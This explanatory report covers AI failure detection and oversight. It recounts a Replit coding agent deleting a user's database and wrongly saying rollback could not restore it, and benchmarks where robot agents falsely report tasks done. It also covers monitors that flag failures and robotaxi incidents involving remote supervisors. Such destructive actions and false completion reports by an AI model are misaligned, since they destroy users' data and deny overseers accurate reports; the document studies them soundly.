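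In a post of 19 July, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that the agent had said it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and reported that it "did work".

In this case, the agent underestimated what its tools could do. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. The published accounts don't show which was true. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", which is how a person might explain such a mistake but is not evidence of what caused the deletion.

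Better documentation might have helped the agent, but perhaps not enough. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback function as covering "any database changes". But the same passage refers to the development environment, where programmers build and test software, so it is unclear whether the function also covers a live database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically, was working on its rollback system, and was building a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code. The separation and the planning mode protect a user's data even if the agent is wrong about what it can do.

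## Robot arms that report success after failing

A robot arm has to constantly judge whether its actions worked, because most of its tasks consist of steps that depend on earlier ones. For example, it cannot carry a bowl to a plate unless it has gripped the bowl.

Two kinds of AI system now control such arms. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. It usually produces no text, so only its next movements can show that it has missed a failure. The other kind is a general model working as an agent, which examines the camera images, reasons in writing, sends commands to the arm and then reports that the task is finished. An agent can therefore make a false completion claim by reporting that a task is done when it is not.

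### Why a VLA can miss its own failure

*LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated arm that had to pick up a black bowl. The gripper missed the bowl, then moved to the plate empty. The models tested received new images from two cameras every 0.4 seconds, so the images probably showed that the bowl was not in the gripper.

A VLA usually learns by imitation. People steer the arm through a task many times, and training adjusts the network until its movements match theirs. Most of the recordings show successes, in which the gripper is always holding the bowl once it has closed and started toward the plate. The network can match these recordings perfectly by moving the arm toward the plate whenever the gripper has closed, and nothing in the training requires it to check for the bowl. Liu and colleagues similarly suspect that VLAs rely too much on familiar patterns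 of movement and too little on what the cameras currently show.

Researchers let six models fail at ordinary tasks, saved 2,178 of the resulting situations, and tested whether models could complete the task from there. OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, succeeded in 94.5 to 98.4% of attempts on the four standard groups of tasks, but in only 15.6 to 32.6% when it started after a failure. Part of this drop is expected because a failure can make the task harder, for example by leaving a coffee pot on its side, where it is harder to grasp. But even when nothing important had moved and the models only had to try again, none succeeded in more than 57% of cases in any group.

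*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports similar behaviour on a real, low-cost arm. Yu and Qiu tested three VLAs and an older imitation model 20 times each on four tasks. The best performer, the VLA π0.5, moved a pen across the table in 19 of 20 trials. It failed 35 of its 80 trials across all four tasks, and in 16 of those failures it misjudged the state of the task, for example by trying to transport an object after a failed grasp. It recovered from 31% of the errors it had a chance to correct, while the weakest VLA recovered from 3%.

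Two attempts to fix this problem by including failures in the training data had disappointing results. Liu and colleagues added 3,184 recordings of people rescuing failed attempts. This raised the success rate of a VLA called GR00T N1.5 from 17.8% to 21.2% after a failure, but only from 86.5% to 87.2% on the standard tasks. The model had learned something about the rescue situations but barely improved at handling its own errors in ordinary work.

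Xie and colleagues, whose LEAF benchmark tests whether robots notice and fix their failures, trained vision-language-action models (VLAs) on a mixture of successful and failed runs. They labelled each run with its outcome, then asked each VLA for a successful run during the test. After this training, π0.5 solved 2 of 31 test cases within three attempts, down from 7, and another VLA solved 1, down from 6. The researchers kept the amount of training the same, so each VLA saw fewer successful examples, which may account for some of the decline.

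### Forty tasks with hidden traps

LEAF, published in November 2026, mainly tests agents. It has 40 simulated tasks, each with a hidden trap that makes the obvious approach fail. In one task, a card lying flat is too thin to pinch. In another, one of four identical-looking storage boxes is an empty carton that collapses under a load. Xie and colleagues made three versions of each task, for a total of 120, and checked every version with two scripted controllers. One controller accounted for the trap and completed the task, while the other did not and failed because of it.

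An agent could move the gripper, look through two cameras and run its own programs. To end an attempt, it had to state whether the task was complete. The test software reported whether the agent had succeeded only after that statement or when its budget ran out. The agent could make up to three attempts, usually with the scene reset each time.

| System | Versions tested | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts |
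|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (agent) | 120 | 50.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (agent) | 120 | 47.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (agent) | 120 | 26.7% | 54.2% |
| DM0.5-MEM (VLA) | 31 | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| π0.5 (VLA) | 31 | 6.5% | 22.6% |

The comparison between agents and VLAs is rough because the VLAs had trained on successful runs of other versions of the same tasks and faced fewer kinds of trap.

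The agents' high scores within three attempts depend on the test software signaling each failure. In a home, an agent that wrongly reported a job as done would stop, so the first-attempt scores better indicate how well the agents would work unsupervised.

The leading agents caught many of their own errors even on the first attempt. Astra made and repaired an error in 87% of its first-attempt successes, and Opus 5.5 did so in 68%. Errors such as a gripper closing on nothing or a key failing to turn are easy to notice, and these agents usually responded by trying something else.

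The agents were much worse at noticing when they had undone a completed step. In the 13 tasks for which the researchers logged intermediate goals, Opus undid a finished step in 36% of attempts and Astra in about half, for instance by knocking blocks off their marks while closing a lid. The agents restored everything in at most a third of those attempts. Once an agent had marked a step in its plan as done, it seldom checked that step again.

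### The cubes on the lid

In the Clear Cover task, the agent has to put two red cubes in a red box and two blue cubes in a blue box. A nearly invisible lid covers the blue box. Xie and colleagues followed Opus 5.5 through three runs that began from the same scene.

In the first run, Opus wrote a short program to locate the cubes by colour. The program found them accurately but could not detect a transparent lid. Opus released the blue cubes over their box, they came to rest on the lid, and Opus declared the task complete.

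For the second run, a fresh copy of Opus received the record of the first attempt and could try again, knowing only that the attempt had failed. It lowered a blue cube towards a height of 4.5 centimetres, but the gripper stopped at 6.14 centimetres. Opus decided that it had grazed the front wall of the box, so it lifted the cube, moved it sideways and lowered it again. The gripper stopped at the same height, which suggested a lid, because a wall would block the gripper only at the edge of the box. Opus instead opened the gripper, looked from above and concluded that the cube was resting on the floor of the box. It spent its remaining commands on small sideways adjustments.

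In the third run, another fresh copy of Opus received the same record and was also told that cubes released over the blue box were stopping on a lid. The researchers did not suggest what to do about the lid. Opus closed the empty gripper and lowered it slowly over the box until it stopped, which confirmed the obstruction. It then placed the gripper just below the edge of the lid, pushed the lid off, and put all four cubes in the right boxes.

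Without that extra fact, no agent removed the lid in any of 36 attempts by four models.

Xie and colleagues looked more closely at false claims on Clear Cover and a similar task, in which a phone appears to fit in a box but transparent end caps make it too long. On these two tasks, agents claimed success in 85% of their failed attempts. In 69% of the false claims by Astra and Opus, the agent noted something odd in its written reasoning, explained it as normal and reported success. In one attempt at Clear Cover, Opus described the cubes as "all resting flat and verified" while both blue ones lay on the lid. In only 14% of the false claims had the agent inspected the scene after its last release.

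A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its behaviour, but in the second Clear Cover run, Opus's movements matched what it wrote. It lifted and shifted the cube after the gripper stopped short, so the unexpected stop affected its actions. Opus had evidence of a problem but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

### How common false claims are

The 85% figure comes from two tasks in which failure looks very much like success, so it is not typical of robot work. Rates on other benchmarks vary widely.

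*RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu et al., 2026) tested agents on 22 longer simulated tasks, some of them with two-armed robots. The agents wrongly claimed success on 24% to 39% of the subtasks they attempted, with Astra the lowest and Claude Opus 5 the highest. These percentages are of all attempted subtasks, including those that succeeded, so the share of failures reported as successes must be higher. The agents could also describe their errors precisely. In one case, Astra wrote that "the tip appears roughly 1.5 cm too high".

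In *CodeActionBench* (2026), three agents made false claims in 15.0%, 26.8% and 34.2% of their failed attempts. In *RUIBench* (2026), the agent claimed completion at the end of 87.5% of failed runs in one set-up. The benchmarks use different tasks and control software, so these rates are weak evidence of which agent reports most accurately.

An agent may fail to use its remaining time to check its work. In *RobotWorld* (2026), an agent based on a DeepSeek model had to drive a robot to a stove. After 345 of the 450 permitted steps, it decided that no more movement was necessary. It kept the robot still for the remaining 105 steps, although the robot had not met the conditions for success.

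### Diagnosis, checking and a checklist

To find out why agents failed, Xie and colleagues gave fresh copies of each model one more try at tasks the model had failed on its first attempt. Each copy received the record of the failure and a different amount of information about it. The table shows how often the copies succeeded.

| Information given | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the attempt had failed | 43% | 29% |
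| Also the measured error, such as the distance from the target | 53% | 50% |
| Also the hidden cause | 93% | 71% |
| Also a repair known to work | 83% | 86% |

Opus's main difficulty had been diagnosis, because once it knew the cause, it could nearly always work out a repair and carry it out. The drop from 93% to 83% is 3 runs out of 30 and may be chance, although the researchers also saw agents follow the suggested repair too rigidly. When Opus and Astra did not identify the cause, they often blamed a slip of the arm and repeated the same movement with a different speed, force or distance. Sonnet 5.5 reached only 61% when it knew the cause, because it also handled objects less reliably.

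Telling an agent to check its work helped much less than knowing the cause of the failure. On the visually subtle failures, Opus succeeded 13% of the time when told to verify every condition of the goal, up from 0%, and 88% of the time when it knew the cause. From above, a cube on a clear lid looks much like a cube in an open box, so looking again may only confirm the mistake, while lowering the gripper provides new evidence.

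Telling agents when a single movement fails doesn't solve this either. When *RUIBench* gave agents automatic reports of failed grasps and placements, they still claimed completion in 81.2% of failed runs, compared with 87.5% without the reports. It tested 30 tasks, so the difference could be a single run. A task can also fail even when every movement works as intended.

Xie and colleagues had more success with a checklist called LEAF-Lite, which they added to the agent's instructions. The agent must make a small, reversible test before any action it can't easily undo, such as releasing an object. After each completed step, it must look again at all the earlier ones. If an attempt fails, it must write down what happened and change at least one important choice. The last rule, which addresses the behaviour on Clear Cover, requires the agent to treat a movement that stops short as a sign that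 it is wrong about the scene, and to investigate.

With GPT-6.1-Sol as the agent, the checklist reduced the rate of false completion claims from 22% to 14%. Success on the first attempt rose from 47.5% to 52.5%, and success within three attempts rose from 75% to 90%. The agent also used about 30% less text per run, even with the extra checks. RPent, a more elaborate system for planning and retrying, raised success within three attempts from 75% to 84%, but it also raised the rate of false claims from 22% to 28%.

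The researchers based the checklist on failures in LEAF and then tested it on the same 40 tasks. Its rules don't mention any particular task, but they may still work better on these tasks than on the problems a robot would meet elsewhere. LEAF is also limited to simulated tabletop work with one arm and a two-fingered gripper, and its designers built every task to mislead. The results are good evidence of how agents respond to hidden causes, but a buyer couldn't use them to estimate how often a kitchen robot would wrongly report that it had put the dishes away.

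### A second model as judge

If an agent judges its own work badly, another model could judge it instead. *RUIBench* tested this idea with a fresh judge that saw only the final images the agent had already received. The judge recognised 70.2% of the false claims of success by agents running in Anthropic's Claude Code and 80.9% of those by agents running in OpenAI's Codex, so the images usually contained evidence of the failure. This doesn't establish that the judge would be a good supervisor, because a judge that rejected every claim would recognise all the false ones.

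In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested outside judges more thoroughly. They gathered 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public collections, 12 of which recorded real robots. Three quarters of the failures were unstaged. Each of 13 detectors received the robot's instruction and images or video of the attempt, then classified the attempt as a success or failure.

The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing scores 0.5. The detectors did best when the outcome was clear from which object had moved. On contact-heavy assembly, such as fitting parts into a task board, none scored above 0.60. In a video of the whole workspace, a fully inserted peg may differ from a partly inserted one by only a few dozen pixels.

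When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to assume success. In one video, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl was still empty at the end. Gemma-4-31B, the best open model in the test, answered that the robot had succeeded and wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. In another case, one of three cameras made some grapes appear to be in the gripper, while the other two showed them on the table. Gemma again answered "success". Navasardyan and colleagues found these examples by reading through errors without a fixed procedure, so they illustrate the bias but don't show how common it is. Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones, so it evidently wasn't making these mistakes because it had thought too briefly.

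Five of the detectors were general models that developers had trained further to detect robot failures. All five scored lower than the models they were trained from, two of them only marginally. One of the five, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in that earlier test were failures, so a detector that labelled every attempt a failure would have scored 79.7%. In a balanced sample of 60 attempts from the same source, RoboFAC-7B correctly labelled all 30 failures but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

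The researchers improved results modestly by having a model choose the part of the picture that would answer the question, then showing the detector only that part. This corrected 223 of Gemini's judgements but introduced errors in 160 others, and raised its balanced accuracy by 2.3 points.

FailBench did not include Astra, Opus 5.5 or the other leading models of late 2026, which might do better. Its detectors used only images, although four of the collections included recordings of force or sound. This may have made contact much harder to judge. In the second Clear Cover run, the clearest sign of the lid was the height at which the gripper stopped, which a judge watching only the video would not have been given.

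### Reading the policy's own signals

A monitor can also use data from inside the system that controls the robot. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for VLAs that raises an alarm during a task, when a person may still be able to prevent the failure. The detector needs no examples of failures and combines two signals.

One signal measures how unfamiliar the situation is to the network. After training, the researchers run the training data through the VLA and record the activity just before its last layer, which is a list of numbers *f*. They calculate the average list *μ* and a table *Σ* of how the numbers vary, singly and together. While the robot works, the detector computes a squared distance from the average:

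*d*² = (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)

For a single number, the score is the square of how many standard deviations the number is from its training average. If the number averaged 10 in training with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 would be three standard deviations away and would score 9. A high score means that the network's activity is unlike its activity in training.

The other signal measures how much the VLA keeps changing its plan. A VLA typically plans a series of movements, carries out the first few, looks again and makes a new plan, so the rest of the old plan overlaps with the start of the new one. Suppose the old plan put the gripper at 30, 31 and 32 centimetres over the next three steps, and the new plan puts it at 30, 29 and 28. The differences are 0, 2 and 4 centimetres, which average 2. The detector divides this average by the distance covered in the new plan, also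 2 centimetres, to get a score of 1. If the new plan were 30, 31 and 33, the score would be only about 0.1. Dividing by distance means that the same disagreement raises the score more during slow, precise movements.

A robot may have a good reason to change its plan once, so the detector keeps a running average, giving each new score a weight of one tenth. As a result, only persistent disagreement triggers an alarm.

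Seligmann and colleagues tested the detector on two VLAs, X-VLA and π0.5, in six real tasks. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a detector that ranks every failure above every success. The combined detector scored between 0.86 and 1.00 for X-VLA and between 0.63 and 0.96 for π0.5. It did not beat every alternative on every task, but the alternatives were too slow to run while the robot was moving. The new detector added only 1 to 2% to the VLA's computing time.

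The two signals caught different failures. Disagreement between plans was most useful when the robot began to jerk about. Unfamiliar activity was more useful when the robot repeated the same attempt endlessly or fell back on a default movement that didn't suit the scene.

The detector can miss failures in which the VLA's plans are consistent and its network activity looks normal, such as when the robot confidently stops too early or ignores its instruction. It might also miss an empty gripper moving smoothly towards a plate. The plans would be consistent, so the detector would raise an alarm only if the sight of the empty gripper changed the network's activity enough.

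These results show that a VLA's activity can contain information about its reliability that the VLA does not use. If an engineer connects the alarm to a brake or a call for help, the robot as a whole has a limited form of self-knowledge that its VLA lacks.

*EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot controller with a built-in check on its own progress. The system starts with random movements and improves them in small steps according to a score. It learns from human demonstrations both how to calculate the score and how the score should rise along the way. If the actual rise departs from that pattern several times in a row, the robot asks an expert to take over, and the recording of the rescue becomes training data. With this check, the system still succeeded 94.0% of the time on a standard set of simulated tasks, about the same as the best earlier method in the comparison.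 In tests on a real two-armed robot, training on the rescues allowed it to handle more situations alone, though it still needed an expert nearby to take over when it asked.

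## Driverless taxis and the people who supervise them

A robot that requests help depends on a person who answers quickly and correctly. Driverless taxis already get such help from their companies' remote assistance staff, who can look through a car's cameras from hundreds of miles away and advise its software. In San Francisco in 2023, a taxi run by Cruise moved before its remote staff could react. In Austin in 2026, a taxi run by Waymo stopped and sent a question to a remote worker, who gave the wrong answer.

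### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars have a much better crash record than human drivers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, publishes its own comparison. The latest version covers 220.6 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver in and around five US cities, up to March 2026.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
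|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |

Waymo's figures come from crash reports that driverless-car companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. Because crash rates differ within a city, Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Both sets of figures include crashes that someone else caused.

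NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.7 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 73% lower. The serious-injury figure is based on only about 3 crashes, where the human rate would predict 50, but chance could hardly explain a difference that large. The comparison does not adjust for the time of day, although driving late at night is riskier. The human rate also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo is being compared with the actual traffic around its cars, which is an easier standard than a sober and attentive driver.

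The record reflects the whole service, including the remote staff, because "without a human driver" means only that nobody was driving from inside the car. It also counts only crashes, so it doesn't change if a car illegally passes a school bus while children are boarding but hits nobody.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco crossed a road against the signal. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi also hit her, stopped, and then pulled forward with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

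Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash. Cruise filed the law firm's report with California's utilities commission in January 2024. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both investigations. The table shows the main events, in seconds before or after the taxi hit the pedestrian.

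| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk ahead. The taxi is moving at about 5.5 mph. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane. The taxi has sped up to about 13.5 mph. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops. |
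| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph. |
| 5.8 | The software responds to a slipping wheel and begins to slow the taxi. |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, about 20 feet further on. |

The taxi had been tracking the pedestrian for half a minute. Its software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could have led to a collision, but did not account for that possibility. About two seconds before the taxi hit her, the software stopped tracking her reliably. The taxi braked because it detected an object in the road ahead, which by then it was no longer consistently classifying as a person. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane.

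The dragging resulted from a separate error. A subsystem classified collisions using what the sensors had tracked just beforehand. This impact was so close that the taxi's body blocked much of the view of its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance, and the subsystem recorded a side impact. According to Cruise's summary of the findings, this classification led the taxi to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but a mapping error prevented the software from recognising this.

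The taxi had therefore registered a collision but had not recognized that the pedestrian was now underneath it. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never identified them as part of a person. A human driver who hits someone and then loses sight of them will assume they are still close by, but once the taxi's software lost track of the pedestrian, it planned its next movement as if she had gone.

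One of the taxi's internal signals did limit the harm. The trapped pedestrian resisted the taxi's movement, which made its left front wheel spin, and the software responded to the loss of grip by slowing the taxi to a stop. Otherwise the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Like the failure detectors for robot arms, this check could detect that something was wrong but not what it was.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure, but the system's design did not cover a person who disappears from view at the moment of impact. Cruise's staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that a driverless taxi will inevitably face strange situations caused by other people and has to respond to them reasonably.

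### A twentieth of a second

The taxi stood still for only about a twentieth of a second before it began to pull over. Cruise's remote staff, contractors in Arizona, connected to it within five seconds of the impact. They could see and hear what had happened, but the taxi had started moving before they had a chance to keep it in place.

Koopman argues that the taxi should have waited for its supervisors' approval before moving. Stationary Cruise taxis had blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews in San Francisco, and Koopman suspects that criticism of those incidents encouraged a design that cleared the road quickly. But collisions with pedestrians are rare, so waiting after each one would add very little to the obstruction. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) makes the same recommendation and says that a safety driver in the taxi could also have prevented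 the dragging.

Waymo handled a collision differently in January 2026. Its car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, then stopped almost immediately in its lane. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, a remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The child had minor injuries. After the San Francisco collision, a bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors had done so.

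### What investigators learned about Cruise

Exponent used the taxi's data to reconstruct the collision to within hundredths of a second, including what the software had detected and how it had classified it. No human driver could give such a detailed account. But the taxi had wrongly labeled the collision a side impact. Exponent could correct the label because the taxi had also kept the video and sensor readings. Regulators therefore have a good reason to ask for the underlying data as well as a system's summary of it.

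People at Cruise also started with an incomplete record. The taxi sent its remote staff a three-second video of the collision within seconds and a 14-second video a few minutes later, but neither showed the dragging. Cruise at first classified the event as a minor collision, although its remote staff had connected in time to see the taxi pulling over. An engineer's message at 3:45 the next morning made clear that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian, and more than 100 employees knew this before the company met regulators later that day.

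In those meetings, Cruise's staff intended to play a 45-second video that showed everything and let it "speak for itself". Connection problems probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing it properly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud. The company's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles says it learned of the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

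Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. This finding is limited because the firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but none of the officials they had briefed. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents but still couldn't determine which video Cruise had shown the Department of Motor Vehicles. Smith (2024) also points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

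In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 driverless systems. According to NHTSA, the defect could make a car try to pull over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and along its left side while children were getting off.

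NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. It had one documented case at that point, but in its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), it judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

Waymo could search its own data, and it later gave its explanation in a recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do next. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes judged that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way.

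The car detected the bus and responded correctly at first. It then misjudged its own effect on the scene by acting as if the bus were waiting for it to move, when the bus was loading children.

Waymo decided on 30 October to issue a fix, and finished installing it on all affected cars on 17 November. On 10 December it filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, the last on 14 November, and of no collisions. The fix stopped the cars from giving their mistaken judgement priority over staying still for a bus, but Waymo's description suggests that it did not necessarily correct the judgement itself.

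The recall report mentions no child in danger, but the Austin school district had described one in a letter to NHTSA, quoted by Michigan Public (2025). The district listed 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, including one in which the car went past "while the student was still in the road". Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports further violations in December and January.

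### A wrong answer from Michigan

The NTSB has confirmed the main facts of one of the January cases in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped on a wide street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

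A Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, both before and after the Waymo car did, and nobody was hurt.

The car did much of what people want from a system that can detect its limits when it stopped and requested human input on the fact that mattered. Human oversight then made the outcome worse, because the car followed a person's advice when it would have been right to stay where it was. Researchers who study automation bias worry about the reverse problem, that people accept a machine's advice too readily.

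Waymo could have made the car less dependent on one remote worker's answer. Suppose that in 1,000 situations like this one, the car is 90% sure that the bus's signals are active, and that it is well calibrated, so they are active in 900. If remote workers correctly answer whether the signals are active 95% of the time, they will wrongly say "No" in 45 of those 900 cases and correctly say "No" in 95 of the other 100. Almost a third of the 140 "No" answers would then be wrong. A car that combined the answer with its own evidence would therefore stay put or ask someone else, since waiting causes only a short delay and a mistake could kill a child.

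These numbers are invented, and the NTSB has not published how confident the car was. If the car was only 50% sure, a "No" from the same workers would be wrong 5% of the time, which is still a high risk with children in the road. The NTSB also hasn't reported what the worker could see or how long they had to answer. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it asked two things at once. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, and the car could not tell which the worker meant.

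The NTSB is still investigating the cause. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use remote staff.

### Whether the fix worked

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that "a majority" of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March".

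According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA will use the query to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening a query does not mean the agency has found that the fix failed, but NHTSA could press for a new or wider recall after its assessment.

The fact that most of the incidents came after the fix is less damning than it sounds. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and the query opened almost a year later. If NHTSA's count runs up to that date, the period after the fix contains roughly four times as many school weeks as the period before it. Waymo's cars were also driving more, covering over four million miles a week by June 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), about twice as many as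 in the previous October. Incidents per mile could have fallen by more than three quarters, and most of the incidents would still have come after the fix. However, Waymo had presented the update as a remedy for the fault, so few incidents should have followed it.

Waymo's reply and NHTSA's statement can both be true, because the later incidents may have happened mostly between November and March. The reply is also narrower than a claim that the violations have stopped, because a citation requires someone to record the violation and issue a ticket. The earliest case in Waymo's recall report did not lead to a citation. The months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

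A software change can test an explanation. If Waymo's cars passed school buses because the software classified the cars as blocking them, then removing that behaviour should stop the violations it caused. But Waymo's update also improved other aspects of how its cars behave around school buses, so even a sharp fall in violations would not show that the company had identified the right cause. Later violations do not show that it was wrong, either. On 12 January the car waited for the bus and moved only after a person told it that there were no active signals, which is a different failure from the one in the recall report. Changing how the software weighs the risk of blocking a bus would not have prevented it.

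To separate these causes, NHTSA needs the record of each incident, including what the software detected, why the car moved and whether anyone advised it. It also needs to know how often Waymo's cars meet a stopped school bus, so that it can calculate the rate of violations. The same figures for human drivers would help settle whether Waymo's cars are better than people at stopping for school buses. Waymo says they are, while Koopman roughly estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that they may be ten times worse. Outsiders can't check either claim against NHTSA's summary of the incidents, which marks both the number Waymo reported and the total as confidential.

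## How explanations change what users trust and which errors they catch

People often have to decide whether to rely on an AI system's answer, and the system may offer an explanation to help. The explanation is useful for this decision only if it makes people more likely to accept correct answers or to reject wrong ones. Some explanations do both, but others make people more confident without making them more accurate.

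### Relying too much and too little

Microsoft's *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (2024), a review of about 50 papers, defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct AI outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Accepting incorrect outputs is over-reliance, and rejecting correct ones is under-reliance.

A common cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight relative to other evidence. A doctor with this bias might abandon a correct diagnosis because the software gave a different one, or overlook a fracture because the software had not marked it.

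Under-reliance gets less attention than over-reliance but can matter more. *Calibrating Reliance* tested over 300 medical professionals on six kinds of diagnosis, including knee scans and heart traces. They gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's. The advice raised their average accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and ignoring good advice was more common than following bad advice.

It therefore makes sense to measure how people respond to correct and incorrect advice separately, as Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) did in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*. Agreement is the share of the AI's correct answers that people accept. Error recovery is the share of its wrong answers that people replace with the right one. If *a* is the share of the AI's answers that are correct, then

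accuracy = *a* × agreement + (1 − *a*) × recovery

A user who rejects the AI's wrong answer but picks another wrong one has not recovered from the error, so recovery usually requires solving the problem, not just doubting the AI.

### Explanations for visual puzzles

Cohen and colleagues began with RAVEN puzzles, in which a person picks which of eight panels completes a visual pattern. In the first experiment, 27 participants answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that had influenced the answer of DCNet, a neural network that solves these puzzles. The researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

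| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Participants became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw its explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. Because the explanation always came last, some of the extra confidence may have come from looking at the same puzzle for a third time.

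The second experiment put 100 people into five groups of 20. One group worked without the AI. The others saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or DCNet's estimated probability for each of the eight options. Everyone attempted ten puzzles, which the researchers had chosen so that the AI was right on six.

The unaided group solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while the four supported groups solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among the four. Participants who read explanations accepted 84.2% of the AI's correct answers but recovered from only 16.2% of its errors (13 of 80). Those who saw probabilities accepted 75.8% of the correct answers and recovered from 37.5% of the errors (30 of 80). Both of these groups had 20 people, who faced four errors each.

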